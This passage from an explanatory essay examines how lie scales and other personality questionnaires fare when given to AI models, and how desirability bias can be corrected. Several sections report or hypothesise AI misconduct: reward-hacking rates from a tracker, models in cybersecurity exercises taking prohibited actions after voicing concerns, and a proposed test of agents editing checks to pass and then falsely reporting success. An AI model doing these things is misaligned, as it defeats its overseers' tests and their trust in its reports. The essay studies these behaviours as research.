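Other evidence suggests that models' moral language is not empty. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found internal directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models. The directions separated Reddit posts that human readers had labelled with these concerns, and strengthening or weakening a direction changed the model's moral judgments predictably. Moral concepts therefore help produce the answers. The experiments measured only judgments,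 so they do not show whether these concepts also restrain a model that has a chance to cheat.

Together, the studies suggest that most of a high score comes from a trained way of talking. Vaugrante and colleagues found that drastic retraining can change a model's conduct and self-description together, presumably because both come from the same character. But ordinary assistants describe themselves in much the same flattering way, and these descriptions are nearly useless for predicting what a given model will do. No study has yet correlated lie-scale scores with conduct across a large group of models, so this conclusion rests on other questionnaires and direct questions.

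### Faults that researchers can now check

Many lie-scale items are about cheating, breaking rules or taking credit for work one has not done. Chatbots had few opportunities to do these things until recently, but models that work as agents have many, and researchers now count how often the models do them.

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reward hacking rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

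| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn during training to cheat. If developers reward a model for passing a check, it can learn to pass the check without doing the task. Gray Swan wants cheating rates very close to zero because agents have chances to cheat many times a day.

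If "ever" covers all of a model's conversations, the Eysenck wording cannot distinguish the most honest model in the table from the least honest, even though their rates differ by a factor of almost 80. A question for agents therefore has to be about how often the behavior occurs.

The tracker measured behavior but, as far as the published accounts show, collected no self-reports, so we can't tell from it whether Gemini 3.8 Flash would deny cheating or admit to it.

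Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published similar measurements for cybersecurity exercises. It defined cheating as stepping outside the exercise's permitted scope or taking an action the rules explicitly prohibited. Another language model read the full record of each attempt, including the tested model's reasoning, and marked violations. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because this reviewing model could miss violations.

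In exercises that required models to break into a practice system, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Such behaviour is closer to hypocrisy than any questionnaire answer. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a standard and broke it, which looks like a lack of moral seriousness on Crisp and Cowton's account. The case is less clear on Kittay's account, because the model voiced its concern in the same record that showed the violation. If it also reported the violation to the user, it would resemble the honest hypocrites whom Jordan's participants did not mind.

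### A paired test for cheating

A paired test compares what a model says about itself with what it does. Suppose a researcher writes 25 programming tasks in which an agent can pass an automatic check without solving the problem, for example by editing the check. The instructions forbid this. She runs each task 40 times, for 1,000 runs per model, and counts the runs in which the model cheats.

She describes the tasks to the model and asks how many times out of 100 it would pass the check without doing the work. She asks this in conversations separate from the tasks, because a model that has just said it would not cheat might behave better than usual. She words the question several ways and averages the answers. Following Blandfort and Pawar, she asks the same question about capable AI agents in general. The figures below are invented.

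| | Prediction for itself | Prediction for AI agents in general | Measured cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: denies cheating, rarely cheats | 1% | 15% | 1% |
| Model B: denies cheating, often cheats | 1% | 15% | 50% |
| Model C: admits cheating, often cheats | 45% | 15% | 50% |
| Model D: admits cheating, rarely cheats | 45% | 45% | 1% |

Model A's denial is accurate, so a lie scale that counted it as a sign of faking would be wrong. But the denial is not evidence of self-knowledge, since Model B gave the same answers.

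Model C gives the strongest evidence of self-knowledge, because its prediction of its own behavior is close to what it does and far from what it predicts for other agents. It has a serious fault, which its self-description openly includes. It would score lower than Model B on a lie scale, and here the lower score would correctly suggest more candid answers, but not better behavior.

Model D appears to overestimate how often it cheats. It gave the same figure for itself and for AI agents in general, so it may have repeated what it had read about AI. The prediction could also be right and the measurement wrong. If Model D recognised the tasks as a test and behaved well for that reason, it might cheat far more often in ordinary work. The researcher could check this by disguising the tasks or searching records of real use.

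Model B is the only candidate for hypocrisy, but the table shows only that its claim is false. The model may not know its own habits, or may not regard editing the check as cheating. To test these explanations, the researcher could first ask Model B whether it completed the task as instructed, immediately after each of the 500 runs in which it cheated and in the same conversation. Because the conversation contains a record of what it did, not knowing its general habits would no longer explain a false answer. Suppose it says "yes" 400 times. She then shows it records of another agent doing exactly the same things and asks whether that agent broke the rules. If it says "yes" for 90% of the records, failure to recognise cheating would account for only about 50 of the 400 false answers. In the other 350 or so, the model judged that another agent had broken the rules but gave a false report when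 it had done the same thing itself.

That would satisfy most everyday definitions of hypocrisy. Kittay's also requires that the false reports serve to mislead someone. To test this, the researcher could tell the model in some runs that a supervisor will read its report, and in others that an automatic log has already recorded every action. More false reports in the supervisor runs, where they could go undetected, would point towards deception, while a similar rate in both would be consistent with a fixed habit of reporting success.

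The number of runs limits how precisely the test can estimate a model's cheating rate. Ten cheating runs out of 1,000 suggest a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, and the real range is wider because the 40 runs of each task tend to turn out alike. With one run of each task, a model that never cheated in the 25 runs could still cheat as much as 11% of the time. If the monitor misses some violations, the model's denials would look more accurate than they are, so the researcher should check a sample of the apparently honest runs by hand.

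The result applies to cheating on programming tasks and perhaps to similar tasks, but not to the rest of a lie scale. To test other items, the researcher would need different tasks, such as ones in which the model could break a promise or take credit for other people's work.

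## Correcting other questionnaires for the distortion and reporting the result

Researchers often give a model a lie scale to find out whether they can trust its scores on other questionnaires. A tendency to choose good-looking answers will distort those scores too. The corrections researchers usually apply to people's scores work badly on models. Changing the format of the questionnaire works better, but it loses some real information.

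### How one tendency affects many scales

Most personality items have an answer that looks better than the others. It looks good to agree that one finishes tasks, and to deny that one worries or manipulates people. A tendency to choose such answers therefore raises scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness and lowers scores for neuroticism and the dark traits at the same time.

If the pull is equally strong in every respondent, it moves the averages but leaves the correlations between scales alone. If it varies, it makes unrelated scales correlate. Suppose two unrelated traits each have a standard deviation of 1, and a pull with standard deviation *u* adds to both scores. Then

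correlation between the two scales = *u*² / (1 + *u*²).

When the pull varies as much as the traits do (*u* = 1), the correlation is 0.5. If the pull raises one score and lowers the other, as with conscientiousness and neuroticism, the correlation is −0.5. A researcher unaware of the pull might conclude that conscientious models are also calm.

The same thing seems to happen in people. Trait scores on standard Big Five questionnaires correlate with one another, and psychologists have explained this with broader "higher-order" factors. Bäckström and Björklund (2020), in *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, reworded the items so that the desirable answer was less obvious, and found little support for those factors.

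In the largest study of shared patterns in models, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, including the EPQ-R, with one item per request. The single dimension that best summarised the differences between models accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, compared with roughly 8% expected by chance for 50 models and 45 unrelated scores. Scores from Paulhus's desirability inventory correlated with this dimension at 0.91 (ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary).

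That correlation does not prove that the dimension is social desirability, because Plisiecki and colleagues weighted the inventory's items to capture whatever the models differed on most instead of using Paulhus's scoring key. Three psychology interns rated 289 items on six properties without seeing any model's answers. Models at one end of the dimension tended to agree with desirable statements, and models at the other end tended to agree with statements about feelings and bodily sensations. Both properties mattered when the researchers analysed them together, but all six explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the dimension.

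So a low neuroticism score is ambiguous in the same way as a high lie score. A model that denies trembling or feeling sad may be choosing the socially desirable answer, or it may be declining to claim a body or an inner life. Meyer and colleagues also found that most models generally favour one end of the answer scale, which can make scales correlate if their items are keyed in the same direction.

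### Discarding high scorers

The simplest remedy is to discard respondents whose lie scores pass a cutoff. If the cutoff is 1.5 standard deviations above the men's average in the 1985 norm, or 13.55 points, four of the five models in PsychoBench have averages above it. Only GPT-3.5 remains, and it had the highest dark-trait scores of the five and a neuroticism score of 21.8 out of 24. Keeping only the models that appear candid would therefore give a researcher an unrepresentative picture of chatbots.

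The rule does even worse with simulated people. GPT-4o's 826 invented students averaged 5.89 out of 6 on the short lie scale in English. Each student who scored below 6 lowers the average by at least 1/826 of a point, so at least 88% must have scored 6. Discarding them would leave fewer than 100 students, and nothing suggests that the remaining students' other answers are more accurate.

A psychologist can drop ten doubtful participants out of 200 and still have a sample to study, but a developer who wants to know about one particular model learns nothing by discarding it.

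### Subtracting what the lie score predicts

The other traditional remedy keeps everyone and adjusts their scores. Ellingson, Sackett and Hough (1999), in *Social desirability corrections in personality measurement*, examined it as a response to faking by job applicants. The researcher first estimates how much a trait score rises with each extra point on the lie scale, then subtracts that amount for every point by which a respondent exceeds the average:

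corrected trait score = *T* − *b*(*L* − *M*), where *b* = *r* × *s*T / *s*L.

*T* is the respondent's trait score, *L* the lie score and *M* the average lie score. The slope *b* depends on the correlation *r* between the two scales and on their standard deviations, *s*T and *s*L.

In an invented example, conscientiousness has a standard deviation of 0.7 in people and correlates at 0.3 with the lie scale, whose standard deviation is 4.3. The slope is 0.3 × 0.7 / 4.3, or 0.049. A model scores 4.5 on conscientiousness and 18 on the lie scale, which is 10.9 points above the men's average of 7.1. The correction subtracts 0.049 × 10.9, or 0.53, from its conscientiousness score, which becomes 3.97.

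This calculation uses a slope estimated from people, and nobody knows whether a point on the lie scale goes with the same amount of exaggeration in a model. A researcher could instead estimate the slope from many runs of one model. However, if *M* is the average of those same runs, the differences *L* − *M* add up to zero, so the correction changes the scores of individual runs but not the model's average trait score. If the model overstates its conscientiousness by one point in every run, its average is still one point too high after the correction.

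Combining the slope from the runs with the human average changes the result, but only because it extrapolates the slope far beyond the data. Llama 2 7B's lie scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 between runs, and their average was 6.6 points above the men's. The researcher would be using small differences between runs, caused mostly by the order of the items, to predict the model's answers at a lie score almost five standard deviations lower.

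A sample of many different models gives a more meaningful slope. But that slope mixes desirability with leanings towards "yes" or "no", and models from the same company are not independent respondents.

The correction also makes trait scores less accurate when truthful answers raise the lie score. If respondents score high on both scales because they really are careful and honest, the correction removes part of the trait it was supposed to reveal. It removes a share *r*² of the variance in the trait scores, or 36% if the two scales correlate at 0.6. Literally true denials cause a similar error. If a model gets eight of its lie-scale points by denying faults that only people can have, such as those that require a job or a childhood, the correction in the example above lowers its conscientiousness score by 0.39.

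Correcting questionnaire scores for socially desirable responding has a poor record even in people, as McCrae and Costa's comparison of husbands and wives showed. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss found in their 1996 meta-analysis, *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*, that desirability scales did not predict school success, job performance or misconduct at work. Researchers testing models should report the trait score uncorrected, alongside the lie score.

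### Rewording the items

If a score can't be corrected afterwards, researchers can instead write questions that are less prone to distortion. Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, argue that socially desirable responding arises when items sound good or bad and respondents want to look good. They gave undergraduates written instructions for rewriting existing items in more neutral terms. The new items were less desirable, but the questionnaire kept its reliability and essentially the same five-factor structure.

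To take an invented example, "I finish what I start" might become "I keep working on a task after others would have moved on", which could describe either diligence or stubbornness. Bäckström and Björklund say the method is "no miracle cure". Their evidence also comes from people, and a model that recognises a personality questionnaire may still work out which answer looks better.

### Okada and colleagues' matched pairs

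A forced-choice format makes it harder to look good on everything, because the respondent has to choose which of two statements is more accurate. If both are equally flattering, neither choice makes a better impression. Okada and colleagues published the most careful test of this idea on models in February 2026.

They tested three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5). Every model answered as the same 50 invented people. The researchers drew each person's Big Five levels at random, keeping the correlations between traits found in real people, and turned them into a short description using phrases such as "extremely" or "a bit". They therefore knew which trait levels accurate answers should produce, which researchers never know when a model answers as itself.

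Each invented person answered in two formats, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a really good impression. In one format, the models rated 60 statements separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they compared the same 60 statements in 30 pairs, from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is). This produced 81,000 answers in total.

To build the pairs, Okada and colleagues began with 100 public-domain personality statements and dropped two about voting. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement was in an adult, from 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged 60 ratings per statement. To check the method, they had the same two models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and the models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.95.

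An optimisation program then chose the pairs. The two statements in a pair had to measure different traits, no statement could appear twice, and every combination of two traits had to appear three times. Within those limits, the program made the largest difference in desirability within a pair as small as possible, then reduced the remaining differences. The worst-matched pair differed by 0.18 points on the nine-point scale, and the average difference was 0.03.

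Okada and colleagues scored the paired statements with a statistical model, because counting how often a respondent prefers the agreeable statements would not work. Each preference for one trait is a preference against another, so everyone ends up with the same total, and someone high on all five traits looks the same as someone low on all five. In the model, a statement's appeal depends on the respondent's level of the trait and how strongly the statement reflects it, and the answer to a pair depends on the difference in appeal between the two statements. The researchers estimated the trait levels that best explain all 30 answers, and used a similar model to score the separate ratings.

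### The size of the shift

For each trait, the researchers subtracted every invented person's honest score from the same person's fake-good score, and calculated

*d* = mean shift / standard deviation of the shifts,

reversing the sign for neuroticism so that a positive *d* always means a more desirable profile.

With separate ratings, all 45 shifts (nine models times five traits) were in the desirable direction and consistently large. With the matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero. They shrank most for the models that had shifted most on separate ratings. Okada and colleagues treat an average shift of up to 0.2 as negligible and one above 0.5 as too large. Most models were above 0.5 with separate ratings and typically fell below it with pairs, though some kept a shift too large to ignore.

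The researchers describe the shifts on separate ratings as comparable to those of people told to fake, but this *d* is not the same quantity as the human effect sizes earlier. Those divide by the spread between respondents, while this one divides by the spread of the shifts. If every invented person's score rose by between 0.4 and 0.6, *d* would be very large even though nobody's score had moved far. When honest and faked scores have the same standard deviation *s* and correlate at *r*,

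standard deviation of the shifts = *s* × √(2(1 − *r*)).

A human shift of 0.75 with a correlation of 0.32, the figure from Huber and colleagues, becomes 0.64 on the new measure. The same shift becomes 1.68 in a model whose two sets of scores correlate at 0.9. The measure is useful for comparing formats within one model, but not for concluding that a model fakes more than people do.

However, pairs often recovered the assigned trait levels less well than separate ratings did. Okada and colleagues measured this by correlating the honest scores with the trait levels they had assigned, and called a correlation of at least 0.70 strong and one of 0.50 to 0.70 acceptable. Most models stayed above 0.50 with pairs, but at 0.50 the scores account for only a quarter of the variation in the assigned levels. Pairs may have done worse partly because they produced 30 answers instead of 60.

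### One pair as an example

The tenth pair sets "Respect others", a sign of agreeableness, against "Remain calm under pressure", a sign of low neuroticism. Both had a desirability of 9.00, the maximum. Suppose a model answers as someone who is rude but calm. The answers below are invented.

| Question | Honest answer | Answer when faking good |
|---|---|---|
| Rate "Respect others" (1 to 7) | 2 | 7 |
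| Rate "Remain calm under pressure" (1 to 7) | 6 | 7 |
| Compare them (1 = respect, 7 = calm) | 7 | 7 or 4 |

With separate ratings, faking hides the rudeness completely. In the comparison, the model can claim more respect for others only by claiming less calm. The two traits are equally desirable, so moving away from 7 doesn't make the model look better. It might still choose 4, "about the same", which would hide some of the difference between the traits.

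If "Respect others" had been paired with "Am the life of the party", which had a desirability of only 6.47, the model could have made a better impression by choosing "Respect others", whichever item described it better. A forced-choice format therefore offers much less protection when the items are not carefully matched for desirability.

### What the pairs cannot detect

In all 30 published pairs, both statements describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end, counting calm as the desirable end of neuroticism. If someone improves equally on all five traits, both statements in a pair fit them better or worse by about the same amount, so their answers hardly change. A fake-good instruction produces this kind of general improvement. The shifts may therefore be small partly because the pairs can't detect that improvement, even if the model is no more honest than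 before.

The pairs have the same difficulty with real differences. In the human correlations that Okada and colleagues used to create their invented people, the desirable ends of the five traits go together, with an average correlation of 0.31. This shared component accounts for about 45% of the differences between the people. If the pairs didn't measure it at all, even perfect answers would correlate with the assigned levels at only about 0.74. The scoring recovers some of it because some statements reflect their traits more strongly than others. Still, the format is better for comparing traits within a model, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, than for showing whether one model is better than another on every trait.

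The experiment also measured how far models obeyed an instruction to fake. *Substance Versus Style* (Smith and Ellingson, 2002) raised a similar concern about research on people, where most of the evidence that desirability damages personality tests came from studies that told participants to fake. Popa and colleagues' models lowered their dark-trait scores when a job description only implied that looking good would help, but nobody has tested the matched pairs in that situation. Answering as an assigned person also differs from answering as an assistant, for which no true profile is available.

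Finally, the desirability ratings came from two models that were also among the nine respondents. Their close agreement with people on single adjectives is reassuring, but it doesn't show that they judge whole statements as people in every culture would. Desirability also depends on the purpose. Staying calm and respecting others may be equally desirable in general, but a bomb disposal unit will care more about calm. In a study of forced-choice questionnaires for personnel selection, Christiansen (2005) found that people with higher cognitive ability judged more accurately which traits a job required, and so raised their scores more successfully. A capable model might raise its scores in the same way.

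### Forced choice when models answer as themselves

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, used the forced-choice format without assigning the models personas or telling them to fake. Six models ranked statements from a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, in groups of three, by how well each described "your nature as an AI". The statements in each group measured different traits and differed by at most two points on a ten-point desirability scale, a much looser match than the 0.18 that Okada and colleagues achieved. The models also rated every statement separately.

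In both formats, the models appeared agreeable and conscientious, with low neuroticism. Ranking separated conscientiousness from agreeableness more clearly and gave much lower extraversion scores. GPT-3.5 differed from the other models on the separate ratings but was more similar to them when it had to rank.

Li and colleagues also report a consistency index from 0 to 1 for each format:

| Model | Ranking groups of three | Separate ratings |
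|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The two columns measure different things. The ranking index shows how often a model puts two statements in the same order when the researchers rearrange the group. It cannot fall below 0.5, and a model that ranked at random would average 0.66, so GLM-4 9B's 0.78 is only 0.12 above chance.

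The index for ratings compares statements that describe a trait with statements that describe its opposite. A model that answers 4 to everything gets a perfect 1, and a model that answers 7 to everything gets 0.14. Llama 3.1 8B's 0.33 corresponds to an average gap of 4.7 points between the two kinds of statement, so it probably agreed with nearly everything. Ranking removes that problem because a model can't put all three statements first.

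It is unclear whether ranking also reduced socially desirable responding, because the study had no second condition that gave the models a reason to look better. Li and colleagues suggest that the lower extraversion scores describe the models more accurately, but they didn't compare the scores with behaviour. They also repeated a question until they got a usable answer, which hides refusals.

Comparisons may also help with questions about conduct. When Blandfort and Pawar asked a model which of two situations would make it misbehave more, instead of how often it would misbehave, the average correlation with its measured conduct rose from 0.04 to 0.22. They point out that a model can answer a comparison without stating an incriminating rate. But a correlation of 0.22 is still weak, and only slightly higher than the one they got by asking about AI agents in general.

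### Checking confidence against known answers

All these methods still depend on claims that the researcher can't check. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) tested models' claims to be correct instead of their claims to be virtuous. Twenty models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 524 questions with known answers. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct.

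Cacioli built six measures from these choices and named them after the checks in clinical questionnaires. The counterpart of the lie scale is the share of wrong answers that a model keeps. A model that keeps a wrong answer has certainly made a mistaken claim, whereas a person who denies ever having been late may be telling the truth. The measure still can't show whether the model knew the answer was wrong.

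A model's profile was invalid if it kept at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdrew at least half of its correct ones, withdrew at least half of the answers that nearly all models kept, or withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones. Four models failed:

| Model | Why its profile was invalid | Correlation between keeping an answer and being right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Withdrew most correct answers | −0.80 |
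| Gemma 1B | Withdrew correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kept at least 95% of wrong answers, and withdrew correct ones slightly more often | 0.00 |
| Qwen 80B Think | Kept 97% of wrong answers | +0.05 |

The other 16 models had an average correlation of 0.18. Cacioli treats the large gap between the groups as the main evidence that the screening works, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the four models were excluded for withdrawing correct answers more often than wrong ones, which automatically makes the correlation negative, so they were guaranteed to do badly on the test. The average of 0.18 is also modest, and the correlation was not significant for 2 of the 16 models.

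The other three models' choices give almost no information about which answers are right, while DeepSeek-R1's give a great deal, but in reverse. Swapping its "keep" and "withdraw" choices would provide a much better guide to its errors than any of the valid models provides. DeepSeek-R1 may have misunderstood the options, so a researcher who finds a result like this should look for a fault in the prompt before rejecting the model.

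Cacioli also tested the rules on eight artificial patterns of answering. The rules flagged the patterns that always kept answers, always withdrew them or chose between the two with equal probability, but passed one that kept 80% of its answers at random. A valid profile therefore needs a second check on whether the choices track which answers are correct. The results also did not carry over well between formats. For 12 of the 20 models, the profile changed when they had to choose whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline before seeing how they had done. Passing this screen is a reason to use a model's confidence in similar tasks, but it doesn't validate the model's answers to a personality questionnaire.

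### A reporting checklist with a specimen

The left column lists what a report on a model's questionnaire scores should include. The right column gives those items for Heron 2, an invented model.

| What to report | Specimen: Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Model version, date and settings | Version of 3 November 2026, tested on 1 December 2026, default temperature |
| Role | Answers as itself, with no assigned character |
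| Prompts and runs | Five wordings, two option orders, 20 runs of each (200 runs), one item per request |
| Lie scale and norm | All 21 Eysenck items, compared with the 1985 men (mean 7.1, standard deviation 4.3) |
| Lie score with only "yes" or "no" allowed | 16.0, or 2.1 standard deviations above the norm; averages for the ten prompts from 14.8 to 17.1 |
| Virtues claimed and faults denied | 2 of 6 virtues, 14 of 15 faults |
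| Lie score with "does not apply" allowed | 9.0, or 0.4 above the norm; 7 answers of "does not apply", scored as zero |
| Refusals | None |
| Control questions | 20 of 20 correct, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no" |
| Trait scores before any correction | Agreeableness 6.1 and neuroticism 1.9 out of 7 |
| Correction for the lie score | None |
| Shift under a fake-good instruction, for 50 assigned people | Average *d* of 1.6 with separate ratings and 0.2 with matched pairs |
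| Recovery of the assigned traits | Correlation of 0.88 with separate ratings and 0.64 with matched pairs |
| Check against conduct | Predicted that it would cheat in 2% of programming tasks; cheated in 110 of 1,000 runs (11%) |

A researcher could summarise these results as follows: "Heron 2 scored high on the lie scale when it had to answer yes or no, but close to the human average when it could say a question did not apply. Its separate ratings changed a lot when we told it to make a good impression, so we do not use them to compare it with other models. Its prediction of how often it cheats on programming tasks was nine percentage points too low. We did not test whether it knew that the prediction was wrong."
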